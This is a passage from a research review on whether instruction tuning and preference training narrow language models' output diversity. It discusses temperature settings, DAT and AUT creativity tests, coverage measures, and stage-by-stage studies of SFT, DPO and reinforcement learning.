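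Word associations allow a more direct test of variety. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave 490 cue words to three tuned models, 100 times each, and compared their first responses with those of about 100 people per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue. The table shows the models' counts and the typicality of their responses. Typicality is how common a response is among people, in standard deviations above the average response to that cue. People's responses averaged 1.67.

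| Tuned model | Different responses at 0.3 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 | Typicality at 1 | Typicality at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to the human number of responses per cue, but its responses were much less typical of people's. Across all 490 cues, it used 9,749 different words, compared with 9,175 for people. Qwen hardly changed. When given *beach* at a temperature of 1, it answered *sand* all 100 times, whereas 47% of people gave that answer.

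The number of different responses measures variety in wording and is weak evidence that a model has more kinds of idea. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared 990 fitness-product ideas from 99 people with 990 from GPT-4o, a tuned model. They sorted each idea by its industry context, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories. When the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.5, GPT-4o went from covering 22 categories to 23, while people covered all 28. The number of different combinations rose from 89 to 97, closing about 7% of the gap with people, who produced 209. At a temperature of 2, the text was often too garbled to sort.

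The effect of temperature also depends on the task. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested four tuned reasoning models at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. On questions about cultural knowledge, the higher setting raised the spread of their answers by 0.1 to 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. On questions about values, the change ranged from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 7.8. Temperature has no consistent effect on DAT scores either. Chen and Ding found a limited benefit, and Nakajima and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised scores for some model families and lowered them for others.

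### Equal, recommended or matched settings

Depending on the research question, an experimenter can use the same temperature for both versions of a model, use the settings recommended for each, or adjust the settings until the two versions match in some other respect.

The best way to measure how much tuning changed the model's own probabilities is to sample both models at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) used a range of temperatures for base and tuned Qwen models that wrote comments on news articles. The tuned models had significantly lower semantic entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread across different meanings. But using the same temperature for both models can exaggerate the base model's range of ideas, because some of its variety may come from mistakes. A low shared temperature can also hide how much variety the tuned model can produce.

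Recommended settings show what a user is likely to get, but they can create a gap on their own. If a developer recommended a temperature of 1.0 for the base model and 0.6 for the tuned one, two identical models would appear to differ in diversity. In the example with three nouns, these temperatures would give an effective number of options of 2.8 for the base model and 1.1 for the tuned one, compared with 2.8 and 1.5 at equal temperatures. Sometimes an experimenter has no alternative. Deng and colleagues note, for example, that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting.

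Matching on entropy tests whether two equally unpredictable models produce different kinds of answer. By design, it hides any difference in randomness. In the example, the tuned model would need a temperature of about 4.3 to match its base at 1, which would fill a real answer with nonsense. Cooling the base model to about 0.22 would match the tuned model at 1 and keep both readable, but would remove most of the base model's variety.

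Entropy also measures only how widely probability is spread, not which answers receive it. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that setting, its output was less plausible than the training text and followed a different distribution. Similarly, in the word associations, Mistral at a temperature of 0.3 and Qwen at 2 gave nearly the same number of different responses (2.9 and 2.6), but their typicality differed (1.62 and 2.47).

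Matching the two versions on quality comes closest to measuring exploration, because it measures how much variety each can produce while its answers remain good. It can reverse a result. Suppose the base model is more varied at a temperature of 1, but only half its answers make sense, while nearly all of the tuned model's do. Lowering the base model's temperature until nearly all its answers make sense might leave it less varied than the tuned model.

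Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) provide a template for this design in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on translation and summarisation, with eleven temperatures from 0 to 2 and ten outputs for each of 500 inputs, and plotted output diversity against quality. Quality was fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it.

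Each curve's score was the area covered by its combinations of diversity and quality, counting only the part above a minimum for both. For diversity of meaning, the tuned Llama 2 scored slightly higher than its base, at 7.7 against 7.1 for translation and 3.3 against 2.8 for summarisation. The base Qwen 2.5 scored 12.0 for translation and 0.8 for summarisation, while the tuned version scored zero on both.

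The two matched pairs therefore gave opposite results. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text without a chat template, which probably explains why the tuned Qwen produced worse answers than its base. Translation and summarisation also allow little exploration, so these results do not establish what would happen on the AUT. They do show that a tuned model can offer as good a trade-off as its base when the temperature can vary.

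### How much of the gap the settings could explain

A difference in temperature could explain a two- or threefold gap in the number of distinct answers. In the word-association study, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 multiplied the number of distinct responses by 1.7 for Mistral and 2.4 for Llama. *The Alignment Tax* found a gap of about 2.6-fold between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. A gap of that size would be weak evidence of an effect of tuning if the two versions had run at different temperatures.

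When both models use the same settings, the sampler probably explains much less of the difference between them. Ansari's results suggest that most of the difference is already present in the models' probabilities, at least for random numbers. A moderately higher temperature would not always remove it. Suppose the tuned Gemma gave 17 a probability of 0.9995, which rounds to 1.000, and the other 29 numbers shared the rest equally. If each number were a single token, 17 would still have a probability of about 0.89 at a temperature of 2. Sampling alone also does not easily explain why the DAT lists from the two versions of Mistral 7B contained 351 and 15 different words.

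No published study appears to have tested matched base and instruction-tuned models on the DAT or the AUT across a range of temperatures. Doing so would show how much the settings matter. An experimenter could take several pairs from different model families and run each model at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with and without a top-p of 0.95. With 100 lists per model at each setting, each pair would produce 4,000 short lists.

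The experimenter needs to measure both variety and quality at each setting. For variety, they could count the different words or kinds of use in a fixed number of valid answers. For quality, the version of the DAT with a cue word would work better than the ordinary one, because it also scores appropriateness. On the AUT, blind raters could judge whether each use makes sense.

The experimenter would then plot variety against quality for both versions. If the base model's curve were higher at every level of quality, tuning would have reduced variety in a way that changing the temperature could not undo. If the curves coincided, the tuned model would be behaving like the base model sampled at a lower temperature, and the gap at equal temperatures would depend mainly on the temperature setting. If the curves crossed, the base model might be more varied when some nonsense is acceptable, and the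 tuned model more varied when nearly every answer has to make sense.

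## One divergent answer versus many different answers

Suppose a tuned model takes the divergent association task 100 times and gives the same ten nouns every time, for a score of 85. Its base model gives 100 different lists that average 75. The tuned model has the higher average, but 100 people who ask it will all get the same ten nouns. The base model could also produce the best single list. If its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6, about one list in 21 will beat 85, and the best of 100 will score about 90.

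GPT-4, a tuned model, is a milder real case. It had the highest average in the main DAT comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, yet 70% of its lists contained *microscope* and 60% contained *elephant*. The chance that two of its lists picked at random would both contain *microscope* is about one in two. The chance that two people's lists would both contain *car*, the most common word among people, is about one in 5,000. A high average doesn't depend on repetition, though. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, its words became more varied and its average score rose.

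### Three measures of variety across answers

The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of answers. An experimenter collects *n* answers to one prompt, computes an embedding *a* for each whole answer, and averages over all pairs:

*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ))

One hundred answers form 4,950 pairs. The tuned model in the example has a *D* of 0 because its lists are identical, while the base model's *D* is well above 0.

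Embedding each list as a whole is important because comparing single nouns could make the tuned model look more varied than the base model, even though it repeats itself. Suppose the experimenter took one noun from each of two lists, measured the distance between them, and averaged the distances over many pairs of lists. The tuned model would produce the same noun twice in one case out of ten, and otherwise two nouns about 85 apart, for an average of about 76.5. The base model's average would be 75 if its nouns are as far apart across lists as within them.

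Even when whole lists are compared, the same average distance can come from differently distributed lists. A model that alternates between two lists 0.9 apart has a *D* of about 0.45, and so does a model that gives 100 different lists, each 0.45 from the others.

Counting distinct ideas separates these two models. On the DAT, this means counting different nouns rather than different lists, because 13 nouns are enough to make 286 different sets of ten. The tuned model in the example uses 10 different nouns in 1,000 places, and the base model could use up to 1,000. *CreativityNeuro* reports that a tuned model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of all its words, on average across six models. *Galaxy*, *quasar* and *xylophone* were among the 30 most frequent words in the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, which come from different developers.

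Counts are harder to interpret on the alternative uses task, where the same idea can appear in many wordings. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) lists 604 uses for a shoe, 532 of them unique, from 109 people. If "unique" means only that the wording differs, the number of distinct ideas is smaller. Counts also grow with the number of answers, so comparing the base and tuned versions of a model requires the same number of answers from each.

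Random nouns would score well on both distance and count, so neither measure shows whether the variety is worth having. The third measure, coverage, is the number of answers in a human-written collection that the model's answers come close to. Nonsense adds almost nothing to coverage because it is rarely close to anything people wrote.

### Different models, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, used pairwise distance to compare 22 models with 102 people. According to their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, they recruited 114 people online and removed 12 as suspected bots. Everyone took three verbal tests: the AUT with five objects, the DAT, and Forward Flow, in which a person starts from a word such as *snow* and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind. For the main comparison, the researchers kept seven models,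 one from each developer, so that related models would not make the group look uniform.

They measured the originality of individual answers and the distance between different respondents' answers. For the AUT, they joined all of a respondent's uses for an object into one text before embedding it.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
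|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests, but their answers were much more alike than people's on all three. Seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the reported significance levels overstate the evidence. But the differences in similarity are between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

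Wenger and Kenett then tested other explanations on the AUT. Models tended to write longer uses than people, so the researchers tried three prompt wordings to bring the lengths closer. The distance between models stayed between 0.427 and 0.466. When they kept only one-word uses, the distance rose to 0.708 between models, but it also rose to 0.850 between people. Five Llama models were about as far apart as models from different developers (0.441 and 0.445). These controls account for the length of each use but not the number of uses in a list. A text that combines ten ideas may lie closer to the average than one that combines four, which could bring the models closer together. The DAT avoids this problem because everyone gives ten words.

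Only the human prompt asked for "creative" uses, and another experiment helps show how much that mattered. When the system message told models to be imaginative, the distance between them rose from 0.459 to 0.503. With an added request for bold answers and the promise of $200 for the highest score, it reached 0.576, still far below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that when Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish.

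The distances in this study are between different models, so they don't measure how much one model repeats itself. Seven models that each gave a single fixed list could look very diverse if the seven lists had little in common. The results matter most to someone who hopes to get new ideas by switching chatbots.

### How much one model's score varies

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave the DAT to 14 tuned models 100 times each, at default settings, and converted every score into a percentile among 8,907 people. The average was the 60th percentile, but individual lists ranged from below the 1st to above the 99th. Llama 3.3 was the only model whose lists all beat the average person. Gemini Pro averaged the 78th percentile, yet 11 of its 100 lists fell below the 50th.

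Such swings are poor evidence that the models explore a wide range of ideas. Changing one word can raise a DAT score by 5.7 points, as an earlier example showed. That would move a list at the human average from the 50th percentile to about the 81st, even though six of the seven scored words are the same. A steady score is equally ambiguous, since Llama 3.3's lists may have been nearly identical or different but equally good. Counting the words across its 100 lists would show which.

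For the AUT, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta asked for 100 uses per object and scored originality with an automatic judge. Every model scored above the average person, with mean percentiles from 66 to 78. But only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human scores. They conclude that people are about 36 times more likely than models to produce standout ideas.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because a "response" here seems to be a whole list rather than one idea. The preprint of *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* gives counts for each model that are multiples of 56, as four trials with 14 objects would produce, and the counts add up to almost exactly 1,061. Averaging over as many as 100 uses pulls a list's score towards the middle. If individual ideas vary independently, an average of 100 varies less than a quarter as much as an average of five. A list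 could therefore contain several brilliant uses and still miss the top 10%. The figure shows that long lists from tuned models are rarely outstanding on average, but it is weak evidence about their best ideas.

### Coverage of human answers

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) develop a way to measure coverage. They randomly split human answers into a reference set and a held-out set of equal size, and draw as many answers from a model as each set contains. They embed every answer, then keep only the directions that account for 90% of the variation among the reference answers.

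The next step is to decide how close counts as close. For every reference answer, the researchers find the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference set. The median of these distances is the radius, *ε*. A human answer counts as covered if at least one model answer lies within *ε* of it:

coverage = (number of reference answers *h* with min *d*(*h*, *m*) ≤ *ε*) / (number of reference answers)

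Here *d*(*h*, *m*) is the distance between a human answer and a model answer, and the minimum is over all the model's answers. A second measure, the in-boundary rate, is the share of model answers that lie within *ε* of at least one human answer. It falls when a model produces more answers that are unlike anything people wrote.

The paper illustrates both measures with uses for a rope. The human answers are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. The model answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's first answer covers both human lassoing answers and its second covers the swing, so coverage is 3/4. The lash matches no human answer, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3. Coverage gives more weight to common human ideas than to rare ones, because one model answer can cover several similar human answers.

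For the AUT, the researchers compared 2,000 reference uses for a rope with 2,000 from each model. For the DAT, they compared 500 complete lists with 500 from each model. They tested five tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families at two temperatures and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The held-out human answers show what a human sample of the same size would cover.

| Source of answers | AUT coverage | AUT in-boundary rate | DAT coverage | DAT in-boundary rate |
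|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.971 | 0.220 | 0.985 |
| Tuned models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.917 | 0.552 | 0.969 |
| People | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.930 |

The higher temperature more than doubled coverage on both tests. It also lowered the in-boundary rate, which Yang, Wenger and So take as a sign that some answers became less useful. But even at a temperature of 1.0, the average model's answers stayed within the human range slightly more often than people's did, so the model's answers had not become unusually strange.

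Asking a model for more answers does little to help it cover the range of human answers. The best model on the AUT, Ministral 8B, covered 0.622 of the human uses with 2,000 answers, while 200 human answers covered 0.631. On the DAT, 500 lists from the best model had a coverage of 0.666, compared with 0.699 for 50 human lists. Pooling the output of all five models at both temperatures gave ten times as many answers as the human sample, but only 84% of its coverage on the AUT and 89% on the DAT. The shortfall was greatest for unusual answers. Among the 30% of human lists farthest from the centre on the DAT, the best model covered only 24% as many as people did, compared with 75% overall.

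The size of the gap depends on the radius. Averaged over models and temperatures, AUT coverage was 40% of the human level with the standard radius, 21% with a tighter one and 76% with the loosest. Models trailed people at every setting and with two other embedding programs. The researchers also had two people and two language models judge whether nearby answers were similar. The judges saw a clear similarity in 77% of the covered pairs on the AUT but only 46% on the DAT, so a "covered" noun list may have little in common with its match.

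Two details may exaggerate the gap on the AUT. The prompt asked models for "feasible" uses, which may have discouraged odd ones. The human data also did not identify who gave each use, so one person's answers could appear in both the reference and held-out sets and make people look better at covering each other's answers.

### Whether the missing ideas are any good

Low coverage would matter little if models left out only bad ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*. They grouped the answers of a tuned model, GPT-5-mini, into clusters of similar ideas, then measured how far each human answer lay from those clusters and how poorly it fitted any single one. For a brick, most answers are about building something or weighing something down. Crushing it to make a dye is far from both groups, and stacking bricks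 for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between groups.

Across 481 human lists of uses for a brick or a knife, people's originality ratings did not fall as this measure rose, as they should have if the ideas that GPT-5-mini missed were worse. A rise of one standard deviation in the measure went with a change of 0.03 standard deviations in rated originality (95% interval −0.06 to 0.13). The researchers had decided beforehand that only a fall of 0.10 or more would matter. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with 66 different models, the human uses for a brick that the models missed were somewhat more original than the rest (0.17).

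These ratings cover originality but not usefulness, so an original but useless idea could have scored well. Another task in the study gives better evidence on quality. About 1,000 students advised a woman whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. Advice that differed from GPT-5-mini's was more original and no worse in overall quality.

People's AUT lists that moved away from the common clusters earned higher scores from an automatic originality judge, but GPT-5-mini's lists scored slightly lower when they did so. Extra variety from a base model would therefore also need a quality check, because the link between unusual answers and higher scores in people may not hold for a model.

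### What a base model would add

These four studies mainly compare tuned models with people, so they show that the models give a narrow range of answers but not that tuning caused it. Pretraining could be the cause. Wenger told Dolan that most language models learn from roughly the same internet text, which would make base models resemble each other too. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also looks for the origin of similar output in base models. Part of the gap may come from comparing one model with many people, since a single person who took the same test 100 times would also repeat themselves.

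Giving each model's base version the same test would separate these explanations. Suppose people cover 0.89 of the human uses for a rope and a tuned model covers 0.50. If its base model covered 0.80, most of the gap would have appeared during post-training. If the base model covered 0.52, nearly all of the gap would have been there before. The experimenter would also have to report the in-boundary rate, because a model can mix nonsense with good answers without lowering its coverage. Adding base versions of the seven models to Wenger and Kenett's design would show whether models from different developers are already alike after pretraining or become alike later.

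The closest published equivalent is the story-writing comparison by Peeperkorn and colleagues. Recall, which is similar to coverage, fell with tuning, while precision, the counterpart of the in-boundary rate, rose. We would expect this pattern if tuning narrows the range of answers, although stories can vary in style far more than uses for a rope can.

Factual questions give a similar result. In *The Alignment Tax*, all ten answers from the tuned Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for its base version. The paper reports that the base model's answers made sense. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well models reproduce the spread of people's answers. Base models did better where people disagreed and tuned models did better where people agreed, but the paper compared groups of models rather than matched pairs.

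For the DAT, the best evidence is still the Mistral 7B pair, whose tuned version used far fewer different words than its base. Word counts don't show whether the base model's words came any closer to the lists people write, but the coverage measure could. Yang, Wenger and So have already tested the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which covered 0.519 of the human answers on the AUT and 0.635 on the DAT at a temperature of 1.0. Its base version is available, so completing the comparison would only require generating 2,000 uses for a rope and 500 lists of nouns with it.

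## Which stages of post-training narrow a model's output

Several groups have compared versions of one base model at different points in post-training to see which stage narrows its answers. None used the AUT, the DAT or a Torrance test. Their tasks range from picking a random number to writing a story, and some are much closer to divergent thinking than others.

### Random numbers, games and poems

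West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. One was trained with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, and one with SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's official tuned version.

Each model produced random whole numbers from 0 to 10, one per answer, until there were 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their choices far more evenly than the tuned ones. But seven was already the base models' most common answer, so tuning seems to have strengthened a preference that began in pretraining. Among the tuned versions, the SFT-only version stayed closest to an even spread and Meta's moved furthest from it.

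The result changed when the models wrote ten numbers in a single answer. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions now used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often include three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none. A list of ten numbers is a poor test of creativity, but it has the same form as a DAT answer, so a habit of avoiding repeats within a list would help a model on the DAT even if it gave nearly the same list every time.

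The models played rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always countered their most likely move, so a predictable player lost. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 at hide and seek.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
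|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all three stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

At both model sizes, DPO lowered the score most in rock-paper-scissors, and SFT lowered it most in hide and seek. Reinforcement learning always changed the score less than DPO did. The stage that lowers the score most can therefore depend on the task, even when the models and their training are the same.

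The poem comparison is closer to a creativity test because people judged originality. The 70-billion-parameter base model, the full Tulu version and Meta's version wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, people compared five poems per model in pairs, with separate tasks for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one and the most pleasant on none. Its winning poem about coffee described adenosine and neurotransmitters, while a tuned model called coffee "a soothing friend".

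The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally likely to win. That is fairly strong evidence for so small a study, but the study covers only four topics and doesn't separate the stages of training. The judges' preferences do suggest a cause, since they had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, preference tuning will push a model towards pleasant writing without rewarding originality.

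### Colours, animals and politicians

An earlier study, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), is more directly relevant to preference tuning. It tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as *chalk* or *obligation*. In the other, they judged similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

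Each model simulated many different people, using variations in the temperature or the text before the question. Each simulated person gave two colours per word. If the colours differed more between simulated people than between one person's two answers, the population contained real differences of opinion and not just noise. Real people averaged 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored well below them. Preference tuning lowered the score by a further 0.495. On the similarity task, it lowered the estimated probability that a population held more than one version of a concept by 0.079. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Of the two Gemma models, however, the preference-tuned one was not consistently less diverse.

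These effects are small, and they do not come from comparing base models with tuned ones. In four of the five pairs, the less-tuned model had already learned to follow instructions. The only true base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of the results. In a later summary, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) describes the loss as relative to "base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts", but there are results only for the comparison with instruction-tuned models. Some pairs also had different SFT data, which could explain part of the effects.

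Naming a colour for a word requires an association, as the DAT does, but the most obvious colour is a good answer. The study is therefore better evidence about how much a model's repeated answers vary than about its ability to produce remote ideas.

### Two routes from one Olmo 3 base model

Researchers had previously attributed the loss of diversity to DPO in story writing, the reward step in other creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could compare the stages directly because the developers of Olmo 3 had released a checkpoint after each one. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and measured the average semantic distance between them.

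The table shows how each stage changed this distance, in percentage points of the base model's value:

| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answering directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the reasoning line's loss of diversity came during SFT, when it was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers generated by just two other models. The direct line was trained on a similar number of examples from a wider range of sources. It kept more diversity after SFT, then lost much of it during DPO.

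However, the direct line's SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the base model. The direct line's net loss of 38 points therefore combines that fall of 62 with a recovery of 24. Broader data seem to have partly reversed the earlier narrowing, but nobody knows how much diversity the base model would have lost if trained on the broader data alone.

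The 93% for reinforcement learning alone should also be read with caution, because these models changed less in other ways too, and training that barely changes what a model does will preserve its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right on a single attempt. The six versions trained only with reinforcement learning got between 50% and 61%, while the finished direct model got 80% and the finished reasoning model got 93%. Diversity also depended somewhat on the reward, as versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

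Story writing is the task in this study most like the AUT, because a prompt has countless good answers and variety is desirable. The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. For both finished models, this number fell to about 2.6, and the average distance fell by 63%. Yet both models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while stories from the versions with only reinforcement learning won about half. GPT-4.1-mini judged these comparisons, and a tuned judge may favour a tuned model's style, but 97% is too large a margin to dismiss as a stylistic preference. It suggests that many of the base model's varied stories were not very good.

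Counting different wordings can also be misleading. As the reasoning line's stories became more alike in meaning, the measured variety of their words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. Making the reasoning models skip that step lowered their accuracy on hard problems but did not restore their diversity, and stories became only slightly more varied.

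### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A base model's answers can vary either because it gives many different good answers or because it makes many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two causes on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between only the correct ones.

Suppose tuning lowers the average distance from 0.40 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.30 to 0.12 among correct answers. The total loss is 0.30, and 0.18 of it remains when incorrect answers are excluded. Narrowing among correct answers then accounts for 60% of the loss, and making fewer errors accounts for the other 40%.

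Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval, a benchmark of following explicit instructions, and for 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it accounted for 38% and less than 10%. The claim that models lose diversity only because their answers improve is therefore nearly right for one set of programming problems and mostly wrong for IFEval.

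Among these six tasks, IFEval is the best guide to the DAT and the AUT because its prompts set rules for an answer but leave the content open. The DAT is similar in that thousands of lists satisfy its rules. This suggests that most of the variety a model loses on such tests would be among valid answers. But an answer counts as correct on IFEval if it obeys the rules, even if it makes no sense, so some of the base model's "correct" variety may have been rambling text in the right format.

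### Four stages of OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues followed an older model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the base version through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They drew ten answers to each of 300 prompts at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff. Two hundred prompts were general requests, and the other hundred came from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that measures how varied a model's answers are.

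Their measure uses a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a reader. The reader processes the ten answers one after another. If they are much alike, the first nine make the last one easy to predict. If they are different, the last one is still surprising. The score multiplies this remaining surprise by the coherence of the answers:

*D* = *C* × *a*ₙ

Here *a*ₙ is the surprise of the last answer in bits per byte (roughly, per character), averaged over many orderings of the answers. *C* is 2^(−*h*), where *h* is the average surprise of each answer when the reader has seen only the prompt. If *h* is 1 and *a*ₙ is 0.8, *C* is 0.5 and the score is 0.4. Ten copies of the same answer score close to 0 because *a*ₙ is tiny. Random characters also score close to 0 because *h* is about 7 and *C* is less than 0.01.

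Before running the tests, the researchers registered three predictions: that the base model would score higher than the SFT version, the SFT version higher than the DPO version, and the base model higher than the finished model. All three held on both sets of prompts.

| Stage of OLMo 2 | General requests | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
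| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in scores on general requests and a little under two thirds on NoveltyBench. DPO accounts for most of the rest. The last step, about which the researchers made no prediction, lowered scores by only 0.005 on general requests and 0.010 on NoveltyBench.

SFT's share of the narrowing is probably too high, partly because only the tuned versions used a chat template. The measure can also reward a mixture of coherent and incoherent text. In the researchers' trials with artificial answers, such mixtures scored 0.41 with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, while coherent answers of several different kinds scored 0.19. A base model that sometimes goes off task produces a similar mixture. The fall from SFT to DPO is more reliable, because both versions used the template and had been trained to answer requests.

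The main results also leave out 111 of the 300 prompts, including 61 of the 100 from NoveltyBench, because at least one answer to each was too short for a fair comparison. All three predictions still held in a repeat analysis that used every prompt and full-length answers.

### Predicting what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that tuning changes which answers a model favours, rather than only making it repeat its existing favourites more often. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured the probability that base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 gave to each human response.

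The base model predicted people better in almost every matched comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Across generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Studies of older models may therefore understate the effect of current post-training, at least on this measure.

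In experiments with a fixed set of options, tuned models picked people's most common choice less often than their base models did. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would leave that choice ranked first as often as before. The result fits Ansari's finding that tuned models avoid round numbers that their base models do not, since in both cases tuning changed which answers a model prefers.

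Binz and colleagues list no AUT, DAT or Torrance test among the experiments new to the collection. The closest experiments are free word association and the Remote Associates Test, a word-linking test of convergent thinking. Many of the experiments study exploration, but in the sense of trying an unfamiliar option when a familiar one already gives good rewards. The study also measures how well a model predicts people's answers, not how varied its own answers are. A model could predict a wide range of human answers and still give a narrow range when it takes the test itself.

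### Training data or training method

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its examples, so the data determine how narrow the output becomes. A model trained on a hundred uses for a brick, each written by a different person, can learn a hundred people's ideas, but if one chatbot wrote them all, the model mostly learns the answers that chatbot gives most often.

Preference tuning can narrow a model even when the data contain only a mild preference. In the standard theory behind RLHF and DPO, the ideal tuned model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

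*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

where *p*₀(*y*) is its probability before preference tuning, *r*(*y*) is the reward for the answer, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a doorstop and a step for hedgehogs start out equally likely as uses for a brick, and the doorstop's reward is higher by 0.2. If β is 0.1, the doorstop becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the two uses remain equally likely. The data therefore decide which answers gain, while the method decides how much a small preference matters.

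The Olmo 3 results fit this account. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the direct line, whose answers still varied widely, and only 4 from the reasoning line, whose answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse, but their discussion is more cautious because the two lines ended with nearly the same diversity despite their different data. They infer that data affect when and how sharply a model's output narrows, and that raising the final diversity would probably require a different method.

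That inference is weaker than it looks because the two lines shared their first round of SFT, drew their DPO prompts from the same pool and finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Their similar end points could result from shared data as easily as from shared methods.

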